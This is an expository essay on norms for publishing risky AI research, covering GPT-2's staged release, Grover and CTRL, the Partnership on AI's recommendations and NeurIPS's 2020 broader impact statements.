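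The replication showed that OpenAI could not keep the model scarce for long, but it is weaker evidence about what a typical spammer could do. The students got their computing power from Google, and their work was easier because they could adapt code that the Grover team had published.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his version but decided against it after talking to other researchers. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, he conceded that his model was not identical to OpenAI's and that he had made "rookie mistakes" in evaluating it, such as mixing training data with test data. Some claimed replications may therefore have been worse than the original.

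### Why other teams released Grover and CTRL

To study defences against fake news, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that could write it. Users could specify a website, date, author and headline, and Grover would write the article. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), the team reported asking people to rate how trustworthy articles seemed. Propaganda written by humans scored 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's versions scored 2.42.

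In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for releasing the model. He thought existing generators could do little damage, because propagandists need text that stays closely on message and Grover still required a lot of human labour. Grover was also easy to replicate, since the largest version cost about $35,000 to train and a serious adversary could afford to train something bigger. Finally, researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build detectors.

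The evidence for the last reason was that Grover detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best alternatives. Its lead was partly due to size, since the winning detector had 1.5 billion parameters and its rivals had at most about 355 million. When Zellers and colleagues compared detectors with roughly 355 million parameters or fewer on text from the largest Grover, Grover scored 79.5%, GPT-2 70.1% and BERT, another language model, 68.0%.

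Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI found that RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 detector of equivalent capacity did. This partly contradicted the idea that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself. Training such a detector requires samples of GPT-2's text, which OpenAI had published in May, but not the model's weights. However, some detectors trained on text produced with one setting did no better than chance on text produced with another. Defenders who have the weights can generate text with every setting and fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

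Vetted access can provide most of this benefit, and the Washington team tried it. It published the smaller Grover models and gave the largest only to research teams that applied, more than 30 by July. Zellers found checking applicants slow and was uneasy that his team had made up the rules itself. The team released the largest model publicly several months later.

Salesforce went further in September, when it released all its trained versions of CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* called CTRL the largest language model yet made public. Users could steer it with codes that requested, for example, a one-star product review or a news story from a particular date. *CTRL* (2019) argued that scientists' voluntary moratoriums had a poor record. The team instead asked experts at the Partnership on AI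 to review the release, imagined ways people might misuse the model, and attached a code of conduct with no legal force.

Socher had earlier criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When he defended the release, he accepted that they were dangerous but treated this as a reason for openness, because defenders need the attackers' tools. He favoured publication on either assumption, so it's hard to see what evidence about danger would have persuaded him to withhold a model.

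### What the debate took from computer security

Shevlane and Dafoe traced much of this argument to debates about software flaws. Even Howard's title used the security term "zero-day", which means a flaw that attackers can exploit before the software's maker has had time to fix it. The table shows where the main arguments came from and what problems each has when applied to text generators.

| Argument in 2019 | Original in computer security | Difficulty with text generators |
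|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: delay release so that others can prepare | Tell the software's maker about a flaw before telling the public | No company can patch the readers of fake news |
| Gokaslan: a delay of several months is too long | Researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw | Nobody knows how long society needs to prepare |
| Zellers, Gokaslan and Cohen: attackers can build their own | Hackers often find flaws independently | Many spammers lack the money or skill |
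| Zellers and Socher: defenders need the attackers' tools | Researchers study attacks in order to stop them | The benefit depends largely on how well detectors work |

OpenAI later made the security argument against secrecy as well. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released a smaller version, because motivated people could replicate the rest.

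### Why the feared misuse did not appear

OpenAI saw no wave of misuse during the nine months, but this does not show that withholding the model prevented one. Perhaps GPT-2 wasn't worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting consistently convincing messages from it was still difficult without a lot of human supervision. Skilled attackers may also have used it without anyone noticing.

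The timing somewhat supports the view that GPT-2 wasn't very useful to attackers. The Brown students' model was public from August and CTRL from September. Both were about as large as the model OpenAI was still withholding, yet by November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. But two or three months is a short time, and OpenAI's monitoring would have missed the most capable attackers.

The episode was a better test of whether a company could carry out a staged release at all. OpenAI shared its models with outside researchers while keeping them from the public, and other companies adopted similar caution. Hugging Face withheld some of its models, and AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that was the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover.

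OpenAI had said that evidence of misuse could change its release plans, but it found none, so nobody learned whether it would have stopped. By November, stopping would have achieved little because others had released larger models. OpenAI went ahead with the release partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

Withholding GPT-2 could only have delayed access to such a model. By May 2024, anyone with access to a suitable server could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20, according to the programmer Simon Willison's blog post on work by Andrej Karpathy (Willison, 2024). The next month Willison quoted Jack Clark, who had helped write the original announcement and now had second thoughts. Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policies, but still supported OpenAI's 2019 call for governments to monitor AI's effects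 on society more systematically.

### Proposals for deciding what to release

Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone thought the debate had become too polarised between releasing and not releasing. Their 2019 paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, separated the decision into what to release, when, and to whom. For example, a voice-cloning team might publish its paper at once, hold its code until another group publishes something similar, and give the weights only to people it has vetted.

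Ovadya and Whittlestone also explained why a lack of misuse so far is weak evidence of safety. Attackers must first realise that a technology could help them, then make it usable and find it profitable. Researchers could generate realistic faces for over a year before websites let anyone do it with a click. The faces were then useful for fake accounts, because a reverse image search can expose a stolen photograph but not an invented face. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this process an "access ratchet", since it is very hard to withdraw a tool once it is easy to use and profitable. By contrast, Face2Face, a method for changing people's expressions in video, had existed for three years without its creators sharing their code, and had not become an easily usable product.

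The two authors acknowledged that limiting access has serious problems. Two harmless papers can become dangerous in combination, and research often advances too gradually for anyone to identify the step that made it dangerous. Sometimes the field's basic goal is dual-use, as with convincing dialogue, which can support people or manipulate them. Some groups may also ignore any agreement. The authors recommended paying experts to assess risks and building shared vetting systems, so that researchers would not have to vet applicants by searching for them on Google.

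In October the same authors looked at why people disagreed. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, thought that most disputes depended on three kinds of belief:

- *Risks*: is misuse a bigger danger than concentrating power in a few wealthy laboratories?
- *Efficacy*: would restricting release prevent misuse, or at least allow time to build defences?
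- *Future needs*: will much more dangerous systems arrive soon enough to justify practising now?

Someone could think GPT-2 fairly harmless and still support withholding it as practice for handling more dangerous models. OpenAI took a similar view, since it had called the decision an experiment and expected concerns about harm to grow.

OpenAI's main practical lesson was that laboratories needed to talk to each other. Solaiman and colleagues had largely failed to find out how close other groups were to replicating GPT-2, which made it hard to judge how much time withholding the model would gain. The Brown team had repeatedly tried and failed to reach the GPT-2 team about technical details. Solaiman and colleagues also suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models, because negotiating each agreement separately took too much work.

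Crootof wanted researchers to consider accidents and wider social disruption as well as deliberate misuse. She also wanted them to ask whether the harm could be reversed, whether victims could trace it and get compensation, and what society would lose if the work stayed unpublished. She left open who should weigh these questions, but suggested that different harms might need different bodies. To get researchers to take part, she proposed making grants conditional on risk assessments, holding people legally liable for harm, and using peer review, as NeurIPS did in 2020.

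## The Partnership on AI's recommendations for responsible publication

In early March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner for members of the AI community. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough that someone might misuse. The breakthroughs included realistic video generation, software that finds security flaws automatically, and models that could converse and understand written text.

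According to *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019), the guests discussed how withholding a result might delay similar research by only a few months or years, since other laboratories could publish their own. A panel should therefore ask what anyone could do with the extra time. Many guests thought it was easier to make a project safer at the design stage than to finish it and then refuse to publish. Several worried about news leaks, which can force an organisation to decide before it is ready.

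Twenty AI researchers then answered a short survey. Some thought openness was best in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and some preferred to share work within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules. Leibowicz and colleagues called the sample unscientific, and it is too small to show how common each view was.

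### Options for releasing risky work

The Partnership on AI then started a project on publication norms, and the project's web page described how organisations acting alone could undermine each other's efforts. A laboratory might delay a release to prepare safeguards, and a competitor might then launch a similar system without any. A team might withhold dangerous training data and then lose its place at a conference that requires authors to publish their data. Talented young researchers might avoid laboratories with strict reviews, because publishing everything is better for their careers.

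Besides staged release, the Partnership suggested several ways to time a publication:

- *Delayed release*: publish once safeguards are in place.
- *Evented release*: publish when something specific happens, such as another group coming close to the same result.
- *Timed release*: announce a publication date in advance, so that others can prepare.
- *Periodic evaluation*: announce a date for reconsidering what to release.

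A researcher who waits to publish may lose the credit to someone else. One remedy was to publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code calculated from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the text but later lets anyone check that the researcher had already written it. Researchers could also show employers a log of papers that a conference had accepted but not yet published. Neither idea would help much unless employers and conferences recognised it.

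The Partnership on AI also drafted questions for researchers to ask themselves. For example, they could imagine that a year later they regretted publishing, and work out why. They would then imagine regretting not publishing, which is a useful check on excessive caution.

The project included case studies of the H5N1 papers and the processor flaws mentioned earlier. Comparing AI with computer security exposed a practical problem with private disclosure. Someone who invents a way to make fake videos could warn researchers who work on detecting them, but anyone can claim to be such a researcher, and searching for the right people may reveal that the method exists.

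The Partnership on AI used a feedback form, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, to ask people to rate 13 possible projects on a scale that began at "actively harmful". The options included an interactive risk-assessment tool, a steering committee of experts, and a campaign for regulation of AI publication. The Partnership did not call for regulation in any of its six final recommendations.

### The Montreal consultations

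On 13 and 20 May 2020, the Partnership held two public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research organisation. The institute's staff combined contributions from the participants with their own analysis in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020). They made six proposals:

1. Create tools for deciding what to publish, such as benchmarks or outside expert panels, and keep a record of papers rejected as too risky.
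2. Allow longer papers, so that researchers can include experiments that failed.
3. Build a network of peers to assess the risks and benefits of new models.
4. Require impact statements at all conferences and journals, as NeurIPS had just begun to do.
5. Make researchers publish the results they expect, including social effects.
6. Ask peer reviewers about risks and benefits, and set stricter requirements for riskier papers.

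The institute's third proposal borrows the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose the principles of a society without knowing what position they would hold in it. Reviewers would similarly consider a model from the viewpoints of people with different advantages and disadvantages. The fifth proposal resembles a practice in psychology, where many researchers publish their hypothesis and methods before running an experiment.

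The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also outlined a scoring system for the sixth proposal. Each risk on a standard list would be weighted by how dangerous it was. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of each risk from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by the risk's weight and add up the results. If the average total across reviewers exceeded a threshold, the conference could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or impose stricter conditions.

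In an invented example, fraud has a weight of 5 and nuisance calls a weight of 1. One reviewer of a voice-cloning paper rates the likelihood of fraud at 4 and of nuisance calls at 5, for a weighted total of 25. Another rates them at 2 and 5, for a total of 15. The average is 20, so the paper exceeds a threshold of 18. If the first reviewer had rated fraud at 3, the average would have been 17.5 and the paper would have passed. The scores make reviewers' reasoning easier to compare, but the outcome can still depend on one reviewer's guess.

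The institute also considered how stricter norms could go wrong. Researchers might take rejected work to a "black market", where it would escape criticism. The institute thought this unlikely, since most people in the field need recognised publications to advance. It was also concerned that a company could use safety as an excuse to suppress an embarrassing finding, and that gatekeepers could discriminate against marginalised researchers. It therefore suggested a public list of rejected papers with the reasons for each rejection. The list would help outsiders spot discrimination, but it could also point malicious readers to the most dangerous work.

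### What the white paper asked people to do

The Partnership on AI published its white paper on 6 May 2021. It advised researchers to publish most work as widely as possible, and to restrict publication only in rare cases where the risks outweighed the benefits of openness. The Partnership could not enforce its recommendations. People from many of its partner organisations had contributed, but the Partnership told readers not to treat the paper as the view of any particular member, so even member companies had not promised to follow it.

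The first two recommendations were for individual researchers, who know their own work best. They should report more in their papers, even when no conference requires it:

- *Contribution and motivation*: how big an advance the work is and what it is for. If a video-manipulation method could produce fake pornography, readers need to know its legitimate uses to weigh them against that risk.
- *Downstream consequences*: what the authors think these might be.
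- *Computing power*: how much the team used. This helps others to reproduce the work and estimate its environmental cost, and it indicates what an attacker would need to train a similar model.

The Partnership on AI also recommended that researchers make it normal to discuss consequences while they work. It suggested holding seminars, asking colleagues in other disciplines, or trying "design fiction", inventing products or situations to explore what a technology might do. It did not expect anyone to foresee every effect, and compared the habit to exercising a muscle.

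Two more recommendations were for research leaders, such as professors and managers at companies. Leaders should review possible consequences early, when a team can still change its plans easily. The review could be a formal approval process or a regular conversation. In one suggested exercise, some people think of ways the research could do harm and others look for remedies. A team that fixes a problem at this stage is less likely to submit a paper that conference organisers feel they must withhold.

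The Partnership on AI also recommended that leaders praise researchers who identify negative consequences. A researcher who raises a problem may fear that a funder will withdraw or that a rival will publish first during a long review. The Partnership thought the field would not learn to anticipate harm if people expected punishment for mentioning it.

The last two recommendations were for conferences and journals. One was to make engagement with downstream consequences part of peer review, whether authors discuss those consequences in a separate statement, in supplementary material or throughout the paper. The other was to set up a separate process for papers that may be too risky to publish in full.

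### Bigger contributions need more reflection

The Partnership on AI proposed that the amount of original reflection on risks in a paper should be proportional to the paper's contribution. Under this proposal, authors would concentrate on what their own work newly makes possible and cite earlier papers for the risks they share with the rest of the field. Otherwise, every team that improves face recognition could warn that governments might use it for surveillance, and readers would get hundreds of nearly identical warnings.

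A team that slightly reduces the background hiss in cloned voices could write a sentence or two and cite a thorough discussion of voice fraud. But if a team reduces the recording needed to clone a voice from ten minutes to five seconds, it should discuss at length what this changes, because a fraudster could now copy someone who has only recorded a voicemail greeting.

The rule saves authors and reviewers effort, but it can miss small advances with large effects. The first team's improvement might finally make a cloned voice convincing over the phone. In a footnote, the Partnership on AI acknowledged that a small step could push a harmful technology past a tipping point. It left such cases to the separate risk review because asking authors to list familiar harms again would achieve little. That is reasonable if someone refers the paper to that review, but a paper with a two-sentence statement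 may attract little attention.

The Partnership also worried that authors would play down their contribution to avoid the extra writing. This is probably a minor problem at competitive conferences, where making work sound unimportant lowers its chance of acceptance. The Montreal scoring system avoids this weakness by tying requirements to risk, but reviewers must then estimate the risk of every paper.

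### Separating engagement from danger

The fifth and sixth recommendations separate two questions that reviewers could easily confuse. One is whether the authors have engaged seriously with the possible consequences of their work. Ordinary reviewers can judge this much as they judge engagement with earlier research, by the breadth, depth and relevance of the discussion. If the discussion is poor, they should tell the authors and take it into account in their assessment. They don't have to decide whether society would be better off without the paper.

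The Partnership on AI wanted a diverse group from several disciplines to decide whether a paper was too risky to publish, because a good reviewer of algorithms may know little about fraud or policing. The group would consider papers that someone had flagged as posing a significant risk but that otherwise deserved acceptance. It would first look for a way to publish at least part of the work, for example by removing certain details, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

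The Partnership on AI also warned against judging a paper's danger solely by how severe its authors say the risks are. If the most candid authors are the most likely to have their papers rejected, others will learn to hide or minimise serious problems. Even candid authors can miss risks, so assessing a paper's danger also requires information from other sources.

Suppose a researcher finds that her voice-cloning method fools a voice check that banks use to identify customers. She submits her paper to a conference where the same reviewers score it and decide whether it is too dangerous. She expects an honest account of the risk to hurt her chances, so she writes that speech technology "could potentially be misused" and adds a sentence about electricity consumption. The reviewers see nothing alarming and accept the paper.

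At a conference that separates risk review from peer review, reviewers give a researcher credit for discussing risks thoroughly, so she describes an attack on banks and suggests a defence. A reviewer refers the paper to the risk group. The group consults someone who knows about bank fraud and asks her to withhold the code until banks have changed their checks. The conference then publishes the paper with her discussion of the risk.

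The separation doesn't completely remove the author's incentive to stay quiet. Her honesty brought the paper to the group's attention, and a vague statement might have spared her the delay. She has more reason to be honest if reviewers mark down vague statements and the group also examines risky papers whose authors disclosed nothing.

### Costs the Partnership expected

The Partnership on AI devoted a section of the white paper to ways its own advice could do harm. Most obviously, following it would take time, when authors already struggled to meet conference deadlines and reviewers had too much to do. Researchers might see the new requirements as box-ticking and resent them, especially if reviews were slow, decisions seemed arbitrary or nobody provided examples of good answers. A superficial rule would also be easy to game. Resentment could make researchers more sceptical of better-designed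 measures.

A review could also create a false sense of security. If a team lists five risks and reviewers approve the list, both may stop looking for others. The danger is greater when the review happens only once, because people's understanding of a technology changes as they use it.

Companies, like individual authors, might have reasons to hide serious risks. A company could discuss a minor problem at length to distract readers from one that affected its main business.

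A frank discussion might also show criminals how to misuse the research, which is an information hazard. One possible solution was to show reviewers the full discussion but remove parts of it before publication. The voice-cloning researcher could then tell reviewers, but not the public, exactly how to get past a bank's check. However, outsiders could not examine the removed parts, and other researchers would learn less from her example. Removing details makes most sense when they would directly help an attacker.

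The Partnership on AI recognised that people from different cultures may disagree about which consequences matter, and that some authors would struggle to express subtle ethical ideas in English. It suggested using international human rights law as a common reference point. It also suggested that workshops could accept stories or parables in place of a standard statement.

### Ideas the Partnership left unfinished

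The recommendations leave much to individual judgement, so the Partnership on AI suggested that the field might one day sort AI research into risk levels. Biologists do something similar with biosafety levels, which tell a laboratory what precautions its work requires. Research might belong in a higher level if it:

- makes some activity possible on a vastly larger scale;
- affects vulnerable communities or involves characteristics such as race;
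- significantly advances a contentious field;
- departs radically from common machine learning designs;
- allows a machine to impersonate people or human abilities; or
- has uses that could violate rights or weaken institutions.

With clear levels, funders would know what they were supporting and authors would know what a conference expected of them. But the list is so broad that a radically new type of neural network could qualify even if nobody could name a way to misuse it. Biosafety levels, by contrast, apply to work with known hazards. The Partnership meant the list to identify research that needed extra scrutiny, not research to avoid.

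The Partnership on AI also hoped AI researchers would explore an advisory body like the US biosecurity board without waiting for a disaster comparable to the anthrax attacks. A less ambitious proposal was a database of experts whom conferences and laboratories could consult. The difficulty was paying the experts. Universities and companies often treat reviewing as part of a researcher's job, but outside experts may have no employer to support them.

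Crootof's "pretext problem" also remained, since companies have commercial reasons to keep code private. The Partnership suggested that authors disclose their funding more explicitly and report any changes their company had made to a paper. It didn't know how anyone would enforce the second rule.

### Who took up the recommendations

Before the white paper came out, NeurIPS had already started doing much of what the Partnership would recommend to conferences. According to NeurIPS (2021), the conference created a separate track for ethically flagged papers in 2020. It announced its checklist about six weeks before the white paper, and the Partnership welcomed the checklist as a step in the right direction. These two recommendations are therefore better understood as an attempt to spread and improve existing experiments.

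The white paper's clearest direct influence was on the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Thirteen days after the white paper appeared, the journal published an editorial, *How to be responsible in AI publication* (2021), which described the advice as timely. Citing the white paper, the journal announced that it would ask for an ethical statement with research that involved identifying people and related sensitive data. The journal's response was not wholly independent, since Liesbeth Venema, who worked there, had contributed to the white paper.

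The journal's rule also differs from the Partnership's proposal in that it depends on a paper's subject rather than the size of its contribution, so it is closer to the unfinished idea of risk levels. This makes the rule easy to apply, but a voice-cloning paper could fall outside it because the method imitates people without identifying them.

Stanford University adopted a practice similar to the recommended early review of research. Its Ethics and Society Review requires AI researchers who apply for funding to identify risks to society and explain how they will reduce them. This gives Stanford more leverage than a conference has, because the researchers have not yet done the work. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) mentions the Stanford programme as a recent development but does not credit the white paper for it.

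### From papers to deployed models

In February 2022, the Partnership, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research organisation) and CIFAR (a Canadian one) held a workshop for conference organisers and ethics specialists. CIFAR's *A Culture of Ethical AI*, published that July, presented the results as options for organisers to test.

The participants favoured combining checklists, which prompt authors to start thinking, with open-ended statements, which may reveal problems that no checklist covers. They wanted practical training for authors and reviewers, and travel funding so that people affected by AI could speak at conferences. They also suggested slowing research down by letting authors revise and resubmit papers, or submit them at any time of year.

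Most participants thought rewards would work better than punishments. Conferences could give awards for careful ethical reflection, much as the white paper had asked leaders to praise people who identified risks. They could also withhold other awards from papers that showed poor ethical awareness.

Some participants reported a problem with the separate ethical review that the Partnership had recommended. According to CIFAR, ordinary reviewers at earlier conferences had flagged papers that didn't need ethical review and missed others that did. An expert panel can't review papers it never receives, so separate review works only if ordinary reviewers have some training or the panel looks for some of the papers itself.

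In December 2022, Madhulika Srikumar and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership, with nine co-authors, reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that most conferences and journals had not begun any ethics review. They were especially concerned about research close to practical use. NeurIPS, which they described as largely a conference on methods and theory, had conducted ethics reviews since 2020, but the leading computer vision conferences had not started.

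This criticism may have been slightly too harsh on computer vision. A year earlier, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) had listed CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, among those that had taken steps to set ethical expectations. Both accounts could be correct if CVPR had issued guidance but had not reviewed papers for ethical problems.

Srikumar and colleagues made three recommendations:

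- *Study the effects.* Organisers should first say what a requirement is for, then survey authors and reviewers and publish the findings. The studies of researchers' responses that they cited all concerned a single conference, NeurIPS 2020.
- *Try more approaches.* Conferences in different subfields should test different kinds of review. They could start with voluntary statements, which give authors less reason to game the process.
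- *Create places to meet.* Organisers, funders, social scientists and members of the public should compare experiences regularly.

When statements are voluntary, authors who write one are more likely to mean it, but those with the most to hide can decline. This makes voluntary statements good for learning what a thoughtful answer looks like, but much less useful for finding dangerous papers.

Srikumar and colleagues suggested checking whether researchers become more explicit about the downsides of their work as a first measure of success. This is fairly easy to measure, but a researcher can write a more candid paragraph without changing anything about the project.

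In 2021, the Partnership on AI noted that AI had no clear line between publishing research and releasing a product. Its next major project in this area addressed that gap with guidance, issued in October 2023, for companies that provide foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. It had consulted people affiliated with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others.

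Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) varies its advice with a model's capability and how its developer releases it. This partly revives the idea of risk levels and applies them to models, which companies can release without submitting a paper to any conference. After public comments, Partnership on AI added advice for organisations that adapt models, host them or build applications with them. The guidance pays particular attention to open models, because their original developers have little control over what others do with them.

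## The broader impact statement NeurIPS required in 2020

The rule NeurIPS introduced in 2020 grew out of a suggestion to peer reviewers. The Future of Computing Academy first met in June 2017. *The ethics of computer science* (Gibney, 2018) described it as a group of young leaders in the field. Many members agreed that computing researchers were neglecting the downsides of their inventions. After several months of discussion, the group's chair, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, and 11 colleagues published a proposal as a blog post in March 2018. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) later reissued it as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something*.

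### The proposal to change peer review

Hecht and his co-authors argued that computer scientists constantly made predictions about how their work would affect society, but predicted only benefits. A team that automated part of a job would praise its system for removing "time-consuming" tasks and not mention the people who did those tasks for a living. They compared this to doctors describing a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects, however serious.

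The group wanted reviewers to require that papers and grant proposals rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, positive and negative. Authors would have to support their claims with research from inside or outside computing, or with reputable journalism. As a first test of what was "reasonable", the group suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. This test is easy to apply, but it favours familiar harms, so a team whose method made a new kind of fraud possible could pass without mentioning it.

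One of their examples was a grant proposal for robots that care for older and disabled people at home. Applicants would normally stress the lower cost of care. Under the reform, they would also have to discuss the effects on the more than one million Americans who worked in home health care, and whose taxes might be paying for the research. They could then argue that the benefits still outweighed the harms, or describe the policies and further research that would make this true.

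Under the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, reviewers would mostly judge whether authors had been open about harm, and they could reject a paper that misrepresented its likely effects. But the group thought conferences should publish even a paper that reviewers and authors expected to do more harm than good. Employers could instead consider a researcher's choice of projects in decisions about hiring, tenure and promotion, as they already do with plagiarism. The group was stricter about grants because it saw no reason for taxpayers to fund research that would probably hurt them.

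The group thought that reviewers in many areas of computing could try this with the next paper they received, citing the blog post as justification. In other areas, researchers would have to discuss the change first.

### What NeurIPS asked for

In February 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every submission to include a statement of the work's potential broader impact, including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences" (*Call For Papers*, 2020). Authors were to discuss both positive and negative outcomes.

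The programme chairs said in the call that they wanted "a balanced perspective". As Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, the chairs also argued that the field's growing influence made it necessary to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". The details were spread over several documents:

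- *Space.* Authors could put the statement on extra pages after the eight pages allowed for content, so they did not have to cut any results to make room.
- *Content.* In its template for papers, NeurIPS (2020) suggested discussing who might benefit, who might be put at a disadvantage, what would happen if the system failed, and whether the method exploited biases in the data.
- *Opt-out.* In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) let them write that the discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or general enough that they foresaw no particular application.
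- *Review.* The form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) had one question on whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact, which reviewers could answer with yes, no or partially. A separate question let them flag ethical concerns, which could send a paper to specialist ethics reviewers.
- *Rejection.* Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its broader impact section.

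### Where the instructions were thin or inconsistent

The template had a looser opt-out than the FAQ. Authors working on any subject could use it if they believed the statement was "not applicable to them".

NeurIPS promised not to reject papers solely over the statement, but said it might reject them on ethical grounds regardless of their scientific quality. Jessica Hullman (2020), in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, pointed out that a reviewer might notice an ethical problem only because the authors had described it well. The reviewer could then flag the paper, and the ethics reviewers could object to the research itself. An author who knew of a risk that reviewers were unlikely to spot would therefore be slightly safer leaving it out. NeurIPS treated the quality of the statement and the danger of the work as separate questions, as the Partnership on AI later recommended,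 but the same reviewer answered both.

Authors also received conflicting information about whether reviewers would see the statement. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to keep reviewing anonymous. But NeurIPS told authors in its FAQ to include the section in the version submitted for review.

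The statement's purpose was also unclear. After reading the official messages and attending related workshops, Hullman inferred four possible aims: to give researchers practice in ethical reflection, to make papers more balanced, to suggest future research on remedies, and to collect data on how researchers respond. A private exercise might be enough if reflection is valuable in itself, but a statement meant to help others decide which technologies to pursue has to be accurate, and someone has to read it.

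The statement's name also caused confusion, because grant applicants knew "broader impacts" as the US National Science Foundation's term for benefits. Ashurst and colleagues suggested that this might help explain why NeurIPS authors wrote more about benefits than harms. It is probably only part of the explanation, because NeurIPS explicitly asked for negative outcomes and authors have an interest in praising their own work. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a small survey of 50 researchers, 56% of whom thought "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement.

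### The unofficial guides

NeurIPS relied mostly on outside sources to explain the requirement. Its FAQ directed authors to the 2018 proposal, a new blog post by Hecht, a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, and one example of a suitable discussion in an earlier paper.

Hecht advised authors to start writing the statement early. He also told reviewers to judge how rigorously authors disclosed impacts, not the impacts themselves, and to be lenient while standards developed. He added that NeurIPS's leaders should probably address this themselves.

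Carolyn Ashurst and six co-authors wrote the Centre's guide. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes it as containing guiding questions, several example statements and an "Impact Stack", which helped authors think systematically through the layers of a technology's impact.

Under this advice, researchers who had built a voice-cloning system might first explain what was new about their method, perhaps that it needed only five seconds of recording. They would then describe the products it could improve, such as speech aids for patients, and the frauds it could make easier, citing evidence for both. They would consider who might lose out, such as voice actors, and what would happen if the system worked badly for some accents. Finally, they might recommend that banks stop identifying customers by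 voice. A poor statement would say only that speech technology has many uses and that people can misuse any technology.

An author who followed only the FAQ could do much less, because NeurIPS supplied opening phrases there that were easy to complete for a paragraph on positive impact, negative consequences and system failure. Hecht and colleagues had expected some authors to write boilerplate and discouraged it, but thought it was better than having papers almost never mention harm.

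### Objections about foresight and theory

Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto complained that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues". He thought social impact was a job for researchers who specialised in it, and suggested that corporate sponsors write statements about their own impact.

Joe Redmon, co-creator of the object-detection system YOLO, replied that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its possible dangers. He thought that virtually no face-recognition research would be published if people took its broader impact seriously. Deborah Raji, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, told VentureBeat that researchers who left the matter to specialists misunderstood their responsibility. She argued that companies were turning research into products so quickly that authors needed to think about how people would use their work.

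Redmon's experience shows that technical researchers can recognise some serious harms, but not that thousands of authors with a deadline would write anything useful about them. Some respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey said they did not feel qualified to do so. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford thought a key difficulty was that people fail to imagine what could go wrong.

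Hecht and colleagues had answered the objection about foresight in 2018. They argued that researchers already made uncertain claims about benefits, so they could not reasonably refuse to discuss harms because of uncertainty. Many harms were also fairly predictable. It had been obvious for years, for instance, that self-driving vehicles could put people out of work. The first argument is a good reply to authors who advertise their work's benefits, but a mathematician who claims no practical benefits can consistently decline to predict harms.

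Some theorists told Abuhamad and Rheault that theoretical work was so far from any application that writing an impact statement was mere speculation. NeurIPS largely accepted this by letting theorists opt out, but it also allowed opting out for work that was merely general. The second exemption is harder to defend, since a general method can affect more people than one built for a single purpose. Hecht and colleagues had wanted even researchers who work on data storage and faster processors to discuss privacy, because companies had used such advances to collect and keep as much data about people as they could.

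### What the rule might achieve and how it might fail

Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS rule with older ways of making researchers consider the effects of their work:

| Mechanism | Research covered | Effects considered | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement | All but very theoretical work | Good and bad, including downstream consequences | After the research |
| Institutional review boards | Research on people | Good and bad, from the research itself | Before the research |
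| Some other computing conferences | Varies | Good and bad, from the research itself | After the research |
| Research funders | All | Mainly good, including downstream consequences | Before the research |

They saw four possible benefits:

- *Anticipation*: researchers understand the likely uses and technical limits of their methods, so they may notice problems before regulators do.
- *Action*: with more warning, other researchers can develop remedies, policymakers can prepare and authors can change direction.
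- *Reflection and awareness*: authors who get used to thinking about consequences may choose different projects later.
- *Coordination*: a large collection of statements can show where researchers agree about risks, and help experts in other fields find issues to study.

Reflection is the easiest of these goals to achieve because it does not depend on anyone reading the statement. In a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog Tech Inquiry, saw "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things". Action is harder because authors write the statement when the project is finished and can usually change only their next project.

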